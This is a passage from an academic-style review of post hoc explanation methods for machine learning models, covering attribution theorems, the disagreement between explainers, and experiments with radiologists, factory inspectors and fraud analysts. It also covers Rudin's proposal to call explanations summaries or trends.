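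An unjustified counterfactual is still true of the model, but it is bad advice because an applicant who followed it would be relying on an accident of training. It could be useful evidence for an applicant who wants to contest the decision, because it shows that the model behaves arbitrarily in cases close to hers. But she would need to know that the counterfactual was unjustified, and a method without access to the training data can't determine that.

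### Why methods disagree

Different explainers often give very different accounts of the same prediction. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, cite a 2022 study by Krishna and colleagues among the evidence for this. It's tempting to conclude that at least one of the explanations must be false, but this doesn't follow. Take the model

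$$f(x_1,x_2)=x_1^2+3x_2$$

and a case where both features equal 2, so the prediction is 10. The gradient is 4 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$, so $x_1$ looks more important. Compared with a reference case where both features are zero, the Shapley values are 4 for $x_1$ and 6 for $x_2$, so $x_2$ looks more important. Both are exactly right. A small increase in $x_1$ would raise the output more than the same increase in $x_2$, while $x_2$ accounts for more of the difference from the reference case.

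Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju showed in 2022 that many local explainers approximate the model by a simpler function around one case, but differ in the neighbourhood they use. If the model is $x_1^2$, the best straight line near $x_1=2$ has a slope of 4, while a line that has to match the model at 0 and at 2 has a slope of 2. No single line is best for both purposes, which is the idea behind their "no free lunch" result that no explainer can give the best approximation over every neighbourhood. Each method may still be best for some neighbourhood, provided that the person choosing it knows which neighbourhood matters. If the model is itself a straight line, the choice doesn't affect the slope.

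Disagreement between explanations is a practical problem even when every explanation is correct, because a loan applicant who receives one list of numbers doesn't know which question the list answers.

### When an attribution is no better than a guess

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that some popular methods can't answer the questions people most often use them for. The theorem covers attributions that are both complete and linear. Completeness, or local accuracy, means that the values add up to the prediction minus the average prediction. Linearity means that when a model adds up separate contributions from the features, the attribution treats each feature on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

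The problem appears even in a model with a single feature. Suppose three lenders score applicants by income alone, and their applicants are spread evenly over five income levels.

| Income | £10,000 | £20,000 | £30,000 | £40,000 | £50,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Model B | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Model C | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.6 |

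Models A, B and C each give a score of 0.6 to an applicant who earns £30,000. Because income is the only feature, completeness requires its attribution to equal her score minus the average score, which is +0.1 for models A and B. She wants to know whether earning more would help. It would raise her score under model A and lower it under model B, but the explanation is the same for both. Model C gives the same scores as model A at every income from £20,000 up, but its attribution for her is zero because it scores people who earn £10,000 higher than model A does, which raises the average. A reader might take the zero to mean that income makes no difference to her score.

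Now suppose she guesses "earning more would hurt" with probability $p$ whenever she sees +0.1. She is right about model A with probability $1-p$ and right about model B with probability $p$. The two always add up to 1, which is what she could achieve by ignoring the explanation and tossing a weighted coin. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that this happens generally if two assumptions hold:

- The feature can vary over some range around the person's value, and the reference data include values outside the range she is asking about.
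- The class of possible models is rich enough to contain functions made of many straight pieces, joined in whatever way is needed. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

The same argument applies to the search for spurious features, where the user wants to know whether the output responds to a feature at all. Bilodeau and colleagues criticize this inference in a real study of clinical trials, which concluded that eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero had no effect on the survival results. The theorem shows that the Shapley values alone could not justify this conclusion, though it may still be true.

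The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every model in a rich class. It does not establish how often real models behave like model B, although Bilodeau and colleagues also report failures on average, both for random polynomial models and in experiments on eight standard datasets. The theorem also does not show that the attribution is wrong, since the applicant's score is 0.1 above the average. The mistake is to read this as a statement about what would happen if her income changed.

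The gradient still answers the question correctly for very small changes. If the model is known to be linear, the attribution and the applicant's distance from the average give the slope, unless she is exactly average. The simplest option is to run the model again with an income of £40,000, which gives 0.7 under model A and 0.3 under model B. Bilodeau and colleagues found that repeated runs of this kind, designed for one specific question, can do better than many complex attribution methods. Oh takes this as support for post hoc explanation, because a method built for one task can be reliable where a general one is not.

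That seems fair, but it requires knowing the question in advance. An engineer who suspects that a model relies on a hospital tag can paste one onto an image and see whether the output changes, but without a suspicion, the engineer doesn't know which of thousands of possible changes to try. Explanation methods did worst in this situation in the tests with planted signals.

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that attributions can fail for far simpler functions than Bilodeau and colleagues considered, with only one group of correlated features. Suppose a model outputs 1 when two conditions both hold, and 0 otherwise. When both hold, each condition gets a Shapley value of 0.5 relative to a case where neither does. A model that adds 0.5 for each condition produces the same values, but removing one condition lowers the output to 0 in the first model and to 0.5 in the second. *Sum-of-Parts* proposes attributing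 the output to groups of features as well as single ones, so that an explanation can show when features matter only in combination.

### How much an explanation narrows things down

Günther and colleagues look at what a person knows after receiving an explanation that she did not know before. Let $\mathcal F$ be the set of models she considers possible. Once she has seen the prediction for her own case $x_0$, the models that remain are

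$$\mathcal F_{\text{predict}}=\{g\in\mathcal F : g(x_0)=f(x_0)\}$$

When she also receives the explanation, she can discard every model that would have produced a different one, which leaves a smaller set $\mathcal F_{\text{explain}}$. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative only if this set is less complex as well as smaller. They measure complexity by how well the models in the set can fit random labels.

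By this standard, she learns nothing from a gradient if all she knows about the model is that it is smooth. Any smooth function can be adjusted very close to $x_0$ to have the required slope there without changing its predictions for anybody else, so every pattern of predictions for other people is still possible. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactuals on smooth functions, and for SHAP and Anchor on decision trees of unlimited size.

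Explanations become informative when their reader knows that the model is simple or stable in some way. Shallow trees are enough for SHAP and Anchor, while gradients require the model's slope and curvature to be small. Counterfactuals require a limit on how fast the output can change, because without one the output at one point doesn't restrict the output at any other. For example, a lender might state that its score depends only on income and never moves by more than 0.02 per £1,000. If the score is 0.5 at £45,000, it must then be between 0.4 and 0.6 at £50,000.

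The lender could instead strengthen the explanation by certifying that it holds for a whole region around the applicant, much as some of the formal explanations discussed earlier do.

Günther and colleagues conclude that for complex models these explanations provide no "tangible information whatsoever" about the decision function, which is a stronger claim than they prove. An applicant who learns that £45,000 would have got her the loan knows something definite about the model and may care about nothing else. The paper's definition measures whether she can work out how the model treats other cases, which matters more to an auditor than to her. The theorems also concern explanations at a single point, so they do not rule out learning about a complex model from many explanations or direct queries.

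### Wrong explanations and silent failures

These results are much stronger evidence that many explanation methods fail without warning than that every explanation is false. A scrambled network can still produce a convincing outline of a bird, and the map for a network that ignores a hospital tag can highlight the tag, yet the reader sees nothing unusual in either case. Some explanations do describe the model accurately. A gradient is the exact slope of the model at one point, a Shapley value calculated in full is an exact average, and a counterfactual is an output that the model really gives.

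This supports Rudin's argument about trust. Unlike her claim that explanations "must be wrong", it concerns particular methods and uses, and some people can check it. The owner of an image network can print the saliency maps for several classes, compare them with maps from a scrambled copy of the network, or train a second copy with a planted shortcut and see whether the explainer finds it. A defendant scored by a secret model can run none of these checks and has to trust whoever supplies the explanation, even though a dishonest supplier can make many explainers give misleading results.

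In *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm*, Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2024) argue that supporters of post hoc methods and of interpretable models have both taken faithfulness for granted. They propose, among other directions, designing models so that people can easily measure whether an explanation is faithful. Explanations could still be wrong, but the errors would be easier to notice.

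## Whether explanations improve people's decisions

Most of the tests described so far compare an explanation with the model it describes. A doctor may care more about whether the explanation improves her diagnoses, and some defenders of post hoc methods want to judge them by that standard. A researcher who signs as Jessica on a statistics blog hosted by Columbia University states the argument that explanations have some value "regardless of how meaningless" they are if they lead to better human decisions. She doubts that anyone would want to build a research programme on this argument, but experiments can test it.

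### The defence from medicine

Hatherley and colleagues accept that post hoc explanations only approximate what a black box does, but argue that clinicians can still use them to predict how a system will behave, make more accurate decisions with its help and justify those decisions. They also argue that people have wrongly treated the black box problem as a single problem with a single solution. A doctor who disagrees with a system and a hospital checking it for bias have different needs, and an explanation may meet only one of them.

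Hatherley and colleagues also compare explainers with human experts, and see no reason to hold software to a higher standard. People rely on experts' stated reasons even though these often don't match how the expert reached her judgement. Experts' explanations can also be biased and encourage overconfidence.

This comparison works when somebody can check the stated reason against the case. If a radiologist says she suspects cancer because of a shadow on the left lung, a colleague can look at the shadow. It doesn't matter whether the shadow or a general impression of the scan first made her suspicious. The comparison fails when people need to know what is driving the decision-maker. Hatherley and colleagues describe, in a footnote, a manager who turns down an upgrade by citing the budget when he is really worried about his own role. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but they concede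 that it is an unreliable guide to action, because finding the money would not change his mind. A loan applicant given an unfaithful explanation has the same problem, since fixing what the explanation cites may not change the decision.

People also rarely trust experts based only on their explanations, since they know something about the experts' training and past results. Hatherley and colleagues partly account for this by proposing to combine post hoc explanations with information about who built a system, how they built it and how reliable it is.

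Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam took a much less favourable view in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021) and warned of false confidence. They also distinguished explaining an output from justifying it, since even a correct account of how a system reached a diagnosis does not show that the diagnosis is right. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, people should instead use explanations to audit and monitor systems for flaws and biases.

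Hatherley and colleagues support their claim about predicting a system's behaviour by citing Wang and Yin (2021), who found that explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change when its input changed. They infer that doctors with this ability can better judge how much weight to give an output, but that inference needs its own evidence. *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people's success at predicting a model's output did not indicate how well the explanations would help them with a real task.

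### Circuit boards and chest X-rays

To measure what an explanation adds, researchers have to compare people who see a prediction and its explanation with people who see only the prediction. Many studies don't do this. Amarasinghe and colleagues cite one by Lundberg and colleagues, in which five anaesthetists predicted when patients would run short of oxygen. The anaesthetists did better with a model's predictions and explanations than with no model, but the benefit could have come entirely from the predictions.

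*Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues, 2024) reports two randomized experiments that made the right comparison, between an AI's score alone and the score plus a heatmap marking the suspicious part of the image. In the first, 48 workers at a Siemens factory in Switzerland inspected 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed a defective board. In the second, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, seven of which had at least one. Everyone saw a score from 0 to 100 and learned that a score below 90 indicated a possible problem.

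Their main measure was balanced accuracy, which averages the share of faulty items people caught and the share of good items they passed. All figures are percentages.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, with heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, with heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6 | 96.3 | 79.1 | 83.8 |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0 | 93.0 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
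| Correct AI predictions followed | 93.5 | 98.6 | 72.4 | 82.1 |
| Wrong AI predictions overruled | 86.4 | 96.9 | 57.7 | 50.8 |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points for the workers and 4.7 for the radiologists. In the published version, Senoner and colleagues give 95% confidence intervals of 3.3 to 12.0 and 1.1 to 8.3. Neither group took longer to decide. These are good results from experienced people doing realistic work, and they show that post hoc explanations can help.

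The radiologists found no more lesions with heatmaps than without them. Heatmaps helped them only by reducing false alarms. The published figures imply that radiologists with only the score reported a lesion in about 32% of the clear X-rays, and those with heatmaps in about 23%. This reduction still benefits patients, since a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary CT scan.

Senoner and colleagues explain both gains by saying that people with heatmaps were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues quote this as evidence that explanations help clinicians tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. But the last row of the table shows that the radiologists overruled fewer wrong predictions when they had heatmaps, so only the factory workers improved in both respects.

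A short calculation shows how accuracy can rise anyway. If the AI is right in a share $a$ of cases, and people follow a share $f$ of its correct predictions and overrule a share $o$ of its wrong ones, then the share of cases they get right is

$$af+(1-a)o$$

The AI's published error rates imply that it was wrong about five of the 50 X-rays, so $a$ is 0.9. Radiologists without heatmaps therefore got $0.9\times0.724+0.1\times0.577$, or about 71%, of the images right, and those with heatmaps got $0.9\times0.821+0.1\times0.508$, or about 79%. Those with heatmaps gained much more accuracy by following the AI when it was right than they lost by missing more of its mistakes, because it was right nine times as often as it was wrong.

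Heatmaps would also produce this pattern if they only made radiologists trust the AI more. The drop in overruling may also be due to chance, because each radiologist saw only five wrong predictions. Either way, the experiment is only weak evidence that the heatmaps helped anyone recognise an error.

The factory result is better evidence for that, since greater trust can't explain why workers overruled more of the AI's mistakes. But it is based on only five mistakes in 200 images, although the difference between the groups was statistically significant. Neither experiment showed one group meaningless heatmaps, so it is hard to know how much their content mattered. When Senoner and colleagues repeated the factory task with untrained people recruited online, heatmaps raised their balanced accuracy by 6.3 points. Much of the benefit may therefore come from showing people where to look, which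 requires no expertise.

### Fraud analysts

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) tested explanations on three professional fraud analysts, with less encouraging results. The analysts reviewed purchases that an online retailer's model was unsure about. They first saw only the details of each purchase, then also the model's score, and finally also a list of the six features that contributed most to the score. The list came from LIME, SHAP or TreeInterpreter, a feature attribution method for models made of decision trees.

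The analysts judged 62% of the purchases correctly from the details alone and 51% when they also saw the score. Half of the purchases were fraudulent, so their accuracy with the score was about what guessing would give. With explanations as well, they judged between 57% and 60% correctly. Hatherley and colleagues list this study among the cases in which explanations made people's performance worse. However, it was the score that lowered the analysts' accuracy, and the explanations seemed to reverse most of that drop, though the improvement over the score alone was not statistically significant.

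Amarasinghe and colleagues, who included several of the same researchers, then repeated the study with the same three analysts under more realistic conditions. They restored the actual fraud rate of 15% and let the analysts pass difficult cases to a senior colleague. They also stopped relying on accuracy, because an analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were under any condition.

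Their new measure was the share of possible revenue lost to the analysts' mistakes. Blocking a legitimate purchase cost the merchant 0.8 times its price, because the customer might pay another way or come back later. Approving a fraudulent purchase cost three times its price. Two new conditions served as placebos. In one, the list contained random features, and in the other it contained useless ones, such as the seconds in the time of purchase or the last two digits of the customer's IP address.

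| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Time per purchase |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase details | 9.5% | 79 s |
| Details and score | 8.9% | 51 s |
| Details, score and SHAP | 9.7% | 67 s |
| Details, score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 66 s |
| Details, score and LIME | 11.6% | 58 s |
| Details, score and random features | 9.0% | 56 s |
| Details, score and useless features | 9.7% | 62 s |

The score made the analysts much faster. The real explanations slowed them down again, significantly so for SHAP and TreeInterpreter, and did not reduce the losses. The analysts did about as well with random features as with real explanations.

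The analysts gave the placebos low ratings for the quality of their information, but this made no visible difference to their decisions. The genuine explanations made the analysts more confident. They were sure of 24% of their decisions with the score alone and 36% with LIME, the condition with the largest losses. This is the false confidence that Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam feared, though the difference in losses may be due to chance.

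The study tested only three analysts at one merchant, which is too few to support a general conclusion. They also saw the conditions in a fixed order, so practice or boredom could have affected the later ones. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually learned to ignore explanations. The results also don't establish that explanations are harmless. The analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and between 38% and 41% with the real explanations, but each condition had only about 75 frauds, too few to tell whether the drop was real.

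### When people bother to check

Overreliance means accepting an AI's prediction when it is wrong. When setting out the critics' evidence, Hatherley and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Vered and colleagues in which explanations did not reduce automation bias (the habit of accepting automated advice instead of looking for information) and sometimes increased it. They also cite a 2019 study by Eiband and colleagues in which people reported similar trust in a system whether its explanations were genuine or empty.

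Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, describe a similar pattern in earlier experiments. When people and the AI were about equally good at a task, explanations made people follow the AI's predictions more often, whether those predictions were correct or not. People did worse on the cases the AI got wrong than they would have done alone.

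Vasconcelos and colleagues don't think this is inevitable. They suggest that people weigh the effort of checking the AI's recommendation against the ease of accepting it, and that the explanations in earlier studies hardly made checking easier. In one study, the AI answered questions about a text, and reading its explanation took about as much work as reading the text. In another, the AI estimated the calories in a photographed meal and listed the ingredients, but people still had to guess the calories in each one.

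This account predicts that explanations will reduce overreliance when the task is hard and the explanation is easy to check. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested it in five experiments with 731 people, who looked for the exit of a maze with the help of a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and those that were easier to understand reduced it more. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when a correct one paid more. In the last experiment, participants put a higher monetary value on explanations for harder mazes.

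The same account fits the other experiments fairly well. A heatmap directs a factory worker to one component, which she can compare in a second or two with a picture of a faultless board. A fraud analyst who reads that six features raised or lowered a score still has to work out what they mean for the customer. In interviews, the analysts said that explanations helped them decide where to focus, but that they wanted more context, such as how the highlighted features related to past decisions.

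It also suggests that explanations will help least in the cases that concern Rudin most. People can check an answer by looking at a circuit board or tracing a route through a maze, but a judge cannot check a prediction of arrest within two years, however clear the explanation, because the outcome is not yet known. She can only consider whether the reasons sound sensible, and the saliency maps for scrambled networks showed how easily a bad explanation can sound sensible.

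Designers can also force people to think, for instance by making them wait or record their own answer before they see the AI's. Hatherley and colleagues recommend such measures against overconfidence. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the main experiment on these measures found that they reduced overreliance but also made people follow the AI's correct predictions less often. Participants performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

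Jessica objects to how these studies measure success. Suppose a doctor knows that the AI is right about a certain kind of scan 90% of the time, that she is right 80% of the time, and that she can't tell which cases it gets wrong. She should accept its answer every time, yet researchers would count a tenth of her decisions as overreliance. Their measure doesn't distinguish misjudging how likely the AI is to be right from acting badly on a correct judgement. Comparing randomized groups partly avoids this problem, because both groups face the same AI errors, but it still can't show whether the radiologists who overruled fewer mistakes reasoned badly or sensibly deferred to the AI.

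### The wider evidence in health care

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a scoping review, describes explainability and the communication of uncertainty as prominent features of system design, with both positive and negative effects. The review also counts 87 studies that compared people working alone with people assisted by AI, 76 of which reported positive outcomes. Those results support the use of accurate AI, but they do not show whether the AI should come with explanations.

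Experts in medical AI still disagree about what to do with such mixed results. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, note the dispute over whether explanation techniques are reliable enough to include in guidelines and standards. *To explain or not to explain?*, an article on clinical decision support, presents the argument that validated accuracy matters more than explanation, because clinicians would rather use information from trustworthy sources effectively than understand completely how it was produced.

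The experiments above do not justify recommending or rejecting explanations in general. Explanations helped most when they pointed to something people could check themselves, and least when they added a list of numbers to an already full screen. A hospital or bank would have to run its own test comparing predictions alone with predictions plus explanations, preferably with a placebo as well.

### Readable models under the same test

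If post hoc explanations must improve people's decisions to be worth having, then interpretable models must too. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) tested whether they do, using a linear model that estimated apartment prices. Some people saw how the model calculated its estimates, while others saw only the estimates. Seeing the calculation helped people predict the model's output when it used few features, but it did not help them catch the model's large mistakes.

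This counts against the view that readability makes a model safe to use. A reader who can see how a model reaches a price can tell that the price is wrong only if she knows something about the apartment that the model leaves out, and thinks of it when judging the price. Working through the calculation may even distract her from the apartment.

A readable model, such as the rule list from Florida, lets a judge see which facts a prediction leaves out. Suppose she knows that a man of 20 has just had a serious accident and can hardly leave his house. The list predicts an arrest because of his age. She can see that it ignores his health, so she knows that her information is new. With a black box she could not be sure of this. But she cannot learn from the list how far to lower the risk, so readability only partly solves the problem Rudin raises, that black boxes combine badly with outside information.

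None of the experiments with inspectors, radiologists or fraud analysts compared an explained black box with an interpretable model. Jesus and colleagues could not make that comparison because they had no permission to change the retailer's model. The experiments therefore provide evidence against some post hoc explanations, but not for Rudin's alternative. The fraud analysts might have ignored a short list of rules just as they seem to have ignored the SHAP explanations.

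### Useful explanations and faithful ones

An explanation can improve decisions without being faithful to the model. The explanations in the maze experiments helped people even though the AI was simulated and there was no trained model to explain. Similarly, the workers in the Siemens factory would have found the missing component just as quickly if the heatmaps marking it had come from a separate program with no access to the network that produced the scores. They needed to know where the board was faulty, and didn't need to know how the network had reached its score.

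An explanation can also improve people's decisions by persuading them to trust the AI, even if its content doesn't help them. In the formula above, anything that makes people follow a good AI more often raises their accuracy, unless it also makes them overrule far fewer of its mistakes. Vasconcelos and colleagues make the same point about earlier studies in which the AI was better than the people it assisted. People could have improved by trusting it blindly, so the improvement did not show that they understood it. If the AI then gets worse, perhaps because a hospital buys a new scanner, that trust will lead them to make more errors.

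A faithful explanation may also make no difference to people's decisions. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the fraud model had picked up the same signals as the analysts. If so, even a perfect account of its reasons would have told them little new. Other faithful explanations are too long to use, such as the guaranteed explanation that kept about 500 pixels of a handwritten digit. And some require knowledge that the reader doesn't have. A correct explanation might show that a purchase scored highly because it happened at three in the morning, but the analyst would still need to know whether the customer works nights.

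All of these experiments measure the decisions of the person who uses the model. The person affected by the decision may need the explanation for something else. If a clerk recorded four earlier offences instead of two, a faithful explanation could help the defendant find the error. With an unfaithful explanation that listed her age as the reason, she would look in the wrong place and lose her chance to correct the record, even if the same explanations made the judge slightly more accurate on average.

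## The proposal to call explanations summaries or trends

Rudin thinks part of the trouble with post hoc explanations is the word "explanation". People who read that a model did something "because" of a feature assume that the model used that feature. Rudin argues that many explainers instead compute useful summary statistics of how a model's predictions relate to the features. She proposes calling these "summaries of predictions", "summary statistics" or "trends", which she describes as an easy fix. She still uses "explanation" for what an interpretable model provides, since that is the model's own calculation. In *The Secrets of Machine Learning*, Rudin and Carlson (2019) write more bluntly that explanations of black boxes do not explain what the black box is doing and are "instead summary statistics of the predictions".

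### Taking out the "because"

Rudin gives "This model predicts you will be arrested because you are black" as an example of a misleading explanation of a model that does not use race. Suppose the model uses only the number of earlier offences and predicts arrest for anyone with three or more. Suppose also that, in a dataset of 100 black and 100 white defendants, 60 of the black defendants and 40 of the white ones have three or more. Restated as a trend, the explanation becomes "The model predicts arrest for 60% of the black defendants in these data and 40% of the white ones."

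The original sentence implies that the model uses race as an input, that race decided this defendant's prediction, and that a white defendant with the same record would have got a different prediction. All three claims are false, and the new sentence implies none of them. It reports only a gap of 20 percentage points, which is real and which a court might well want to know about. It also drops the word "you", because the trend describes two groups and doesn't determine what the model predicts for any one person. For example, a black defendant with a single earlier offence belongs to the 40% for whom the model predicts no arrest.

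The trend does not show that the model ignores race, either, because a model that added points for being black could produce the same two percentages. A judge can't learn from the new sentence whether the model uses race, but at least the sentence doesn't give her a wrong answer.

### Explanations as statistics of functions

Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, develop a similar idea formally. A statistic in the ordinary sense condenses something complicated into a few numbers, as an average does with the incomes of a whole country. They define a statistic of a function as a rule

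$$F(f,D,x)=(s_1,\dots,s_k)$$

The rule takes a model $f$, a distribution of data $D$ and one case $x$, and returns $k$ numbers. A Shapley value uses all three inputs, but the derivative that produces a saliency map uses only the model and the case, and a model's error rate uses only the model and the data. Bordt and colleagues also include LIME and the counterfactual given by the nearest input with a different label, and conclude that the definition covers most if not all local post hoc methods. It also covers fairness measures, so the 20-point gap above is a statistic in the same sense as a SHAP value.

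A partial dependence curve is an especially clear case, because it is simply an average. To find its height at a value $v$ of feature $j$, an analyst sets that feature to $v$ for everyone in the data, leaves their other features alone, runs the model and averages the outputs:

$$\mathrm{PD}_j(v)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(v,\,x_{i,-j})$$

Here $x_{i,-j}$ stands for all of person $i$'s features except $j$. Repeating this for different values of $v$ gives the curve.

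Suppose a hospital's model uses the number of tablets a patient takes each day and whether she carries a certain gene variant to predict her risk of a complication. The first two rows of the table are the model's predictions, and the other two are partial dependence curves for the number of tablets.

| | No tablets | One tablet | Two tablets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk, carriers | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
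| Predicted risk, everyone else | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average if 50% of patients are carriers | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Average if 70% of patients are carriers | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.48 |

If half the patients are carriers, the curve is flat. Going from no tablets to two raises carriers' predicted risk by 40 percentage points and lowers everyone else's by the same amount, so the changes cancel out. A doctor who saw only the curve might conclude that the model ignores the dose. At a hospital where 70% of patients are carriers, the same model's curve rises, and a doctor might conclude that tablets raise the predicted risk, which is wrong for the other 30%. Drawing a separate line for each patient would reveal the two groups at either hospital.

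### Where the errors go

The flat curve correctly shows the average of the model's outputs at each dose, which is 0.40. Any statistic of a function is correct in this sense if the analyst calculates it properly. SHAP software usually estimates its values and LIME relies on random samples, so their results can contain errors, but in principle an analyst can reduce these with more computing. The doctor makes a more serious mistake when she concludes that the dose doesn't matter because the average doesn't change.

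The renaming is awkward for Rudin's claim that explanations "must be wrong". She argued that anything short of a complete match with the black box is wrong somewhere, but nobody calls an average wrong because most people differ from it. In the earlier court example, a surrogate with one rule gave the same prediction as the black box in 90 of 100 cases. The rule is wrong in ten cases as an explanation of all 100, but the statement "this rule matches 90 of the 100 predictions" is true. If Rudin's opponents accept the new name, she has to object instead that summaries are not enough for high-stakes decisions or that people misread them, and both objections are easier to defend than her original claim.

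Misreading is the main concern for Bordt and colleagues too. They say that a statistic has an interpretation if it captures an intuitive idea and its relationship to that idea is clear. Counterfactuals meet this standard because they show what would have to change to get a different prediction. The if-then rules that Anchor produces also meet it. Feature attributions mostly don't. They are all supposed to show which features are important, but their results differ so much between methods that they can't all be capturing the same idea. Bordt and colleagues contrast this with computability, where mathematicians proposed several definitions that turned out to be equivalent, which is good evidence that the definitions captured the intuitive idea.

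They also describe a second way to justify a definition: list the properties that any acceptable version must have, then prove that only one candidate has them all. Lloyd Shapley gave such a proof for Shapley values in games in 1953, and Lundberg and Lee extended it to models. The proof shows how to divide a prediction among the features once someone has decided to divide it, but not whether a feature's share is what a doctor means by importance. In one of the earlier lending examples, income had an attribution of zero although a raise would have changed the applicant's score. Bordt and colleagues say it is a common error to conclude from such a zero that a feature is irrelevant, or to treat a zero for race or sex as proof that a model is fair. They recommend computing a fairness measure directly instead.

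Bordt and colleagues are sceptical of tests to find the best explanation method. They compare this to testing on sample datasets whether the mean or the median is the better statistic, which would be absurd because each answers a different question. This seems right about what the numbers mean, but an engineer with a particular job in mind, such as finding a hospital tag that a network relies on, can still test which method does that job. Bordt and colleagues accept that benchmarks can be useful for studying how methods behave in practice.

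The history of p-values gives little reason to expect much from renaming explanations. A p-value is the probability of getting data at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true. Students learn this definition in introductory courses, and nobody calls a p-value an explanation, yet researchers often take it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Bordt and colleagues conclude that most explanation methods, which are at least as complicated as p-values, will mainly help experts. A defendant may be less likely to think she has been given the reason for her score if the explanation is called "summary statistics of predictions", but the new name will not make the numbers easier for her to understand.

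### Counterfactuals and single cases

The new names do not suit every method. The counterfactual "With an income of £45,000 you would have got the loan" fits the formal definition of a statistic, but it describes what the model does with one altered application, so it isn't a summary in the ordinary sense. Calling it a trend would be misleading, since another applicant with £45,000 might be refused. Rudin's proposal doesn't require renaming counterfactuals. She wants people to stop using the word "explanation" for approximations of a model's predictions, and a counterfactual isn't an approximation. Her own objection to counterfactuals concerns which change is easiest for the applicant, not what they are called.

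A SHAP value for one patient is an average, so "summary statistic" fits. "Trend" fits less well because it suggests a pattern across many patients, and a carrier on two tablets would have a different value from a non-carrier on the same dose. A LIME explanation is closer to a trend, though only among altered copies of one case.

Rudin and her collaborators had already tried to write trend statements for single decisions. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2018), in *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk*, built a readable model of loan defaults for a competition run by FICO, the credit-scoring company. They also offered short rules about individual applicants, which they called "summaries rather than explanations". According to one rule, the model predicted a high risk of default for all 700 people in the data who had an external risk estimate of 63 or less and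 had used at least 73% of their revolving credit.

A lender may refuse someone for having too many accounts open when another customer with the same number may have got a loan. To avoid such inconsistent reasons, Rudin and Shaposhnik (2019), in *Globally-Consistent Rule-Based Summary-Explanations for Machine Learning Models*, require that a rule cover the applicant and have no exceptions in the data. Among the rules that qualify, their algorithm looks for one that has few conditions and covers many people. It needs only a table of past cases with the model's predictions, so an outsider could use it on a secret model.

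This guarantee is weaker than that of the abductive explanations described earlier, which hold for every possible input. The next applicant could be the first exception. The rule can also include a feature that the model does not use, as Rudin and Shaposhnik acknowledge. In their example, all 500 people with less than five years of credit history were predicted to default, and they point out that this would be true whether or not the model uses credit history. The lender from the first section, whose model used only income and whose poorer customers all lived south of the river, could truthfully write "All applicants who live south of the river were refused." That statement is a summary, but nearly everyone who received it would think they had been refused because of their address.

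### Someone who is owed a reason

An applicant who asks why a lender refused her wants to know what in her file made the difference. The sentence about the river does not answer that question, even if the lender calls it a summary or a trend, and if the law entitles her to a reason, the lender still has to give her one. The modest name could even benefit the lender, because describing "a trend in our predictions" does not commit it to any claim about her case.

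In an appendix, Rudin describes what a real answer would look like. Suppose a model refuses a loan if the applicant meets any one of several combinations of conditions, and one combination is a recent missed payment and a high percentage of accounts in arrears. If an applicant meets both conditions, the lender can give her that combination as the reason, which Rudin calls a defining reason. Nothing else in her file could have changed the decision, so the lender can leave out the rest of the model, even if it runs to several pages.

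A summary of a black box's past predictions might use the same words. The defining reason is part of the calculation that refused her, while the summary is a pattern someone found in the results. She can't tell which she has from the sentence alone, so an honest label has some value because she can learn from it that she has a pattern. To get the reason, she needs a different kind of model or a different kind of access to this one.

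### Explanations in science are partial too

Philosophers who defend idealization, such as Fleisher, could object that an account can leave things out and still be called an explanation, as nearly all scientific explanations do. For example, physicists use the ideal gas law to explain why heating a sealed container of gas raises the pressure inside, even though the law ignores the attraction between molecules.

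The objection works against Rudin's argument from imperfect fidelity, but less well against her argument for the new name, which is about explanations that cite features the model never used. The gas law keeps temperature and volume, which affect the pressure, whereas a rule about addresses includes nothing that affects a model that uses only income. Fleisher could reasonably keep the word "explanation" for methods that pick out features that make a difference to the model, and give it up for the rest.

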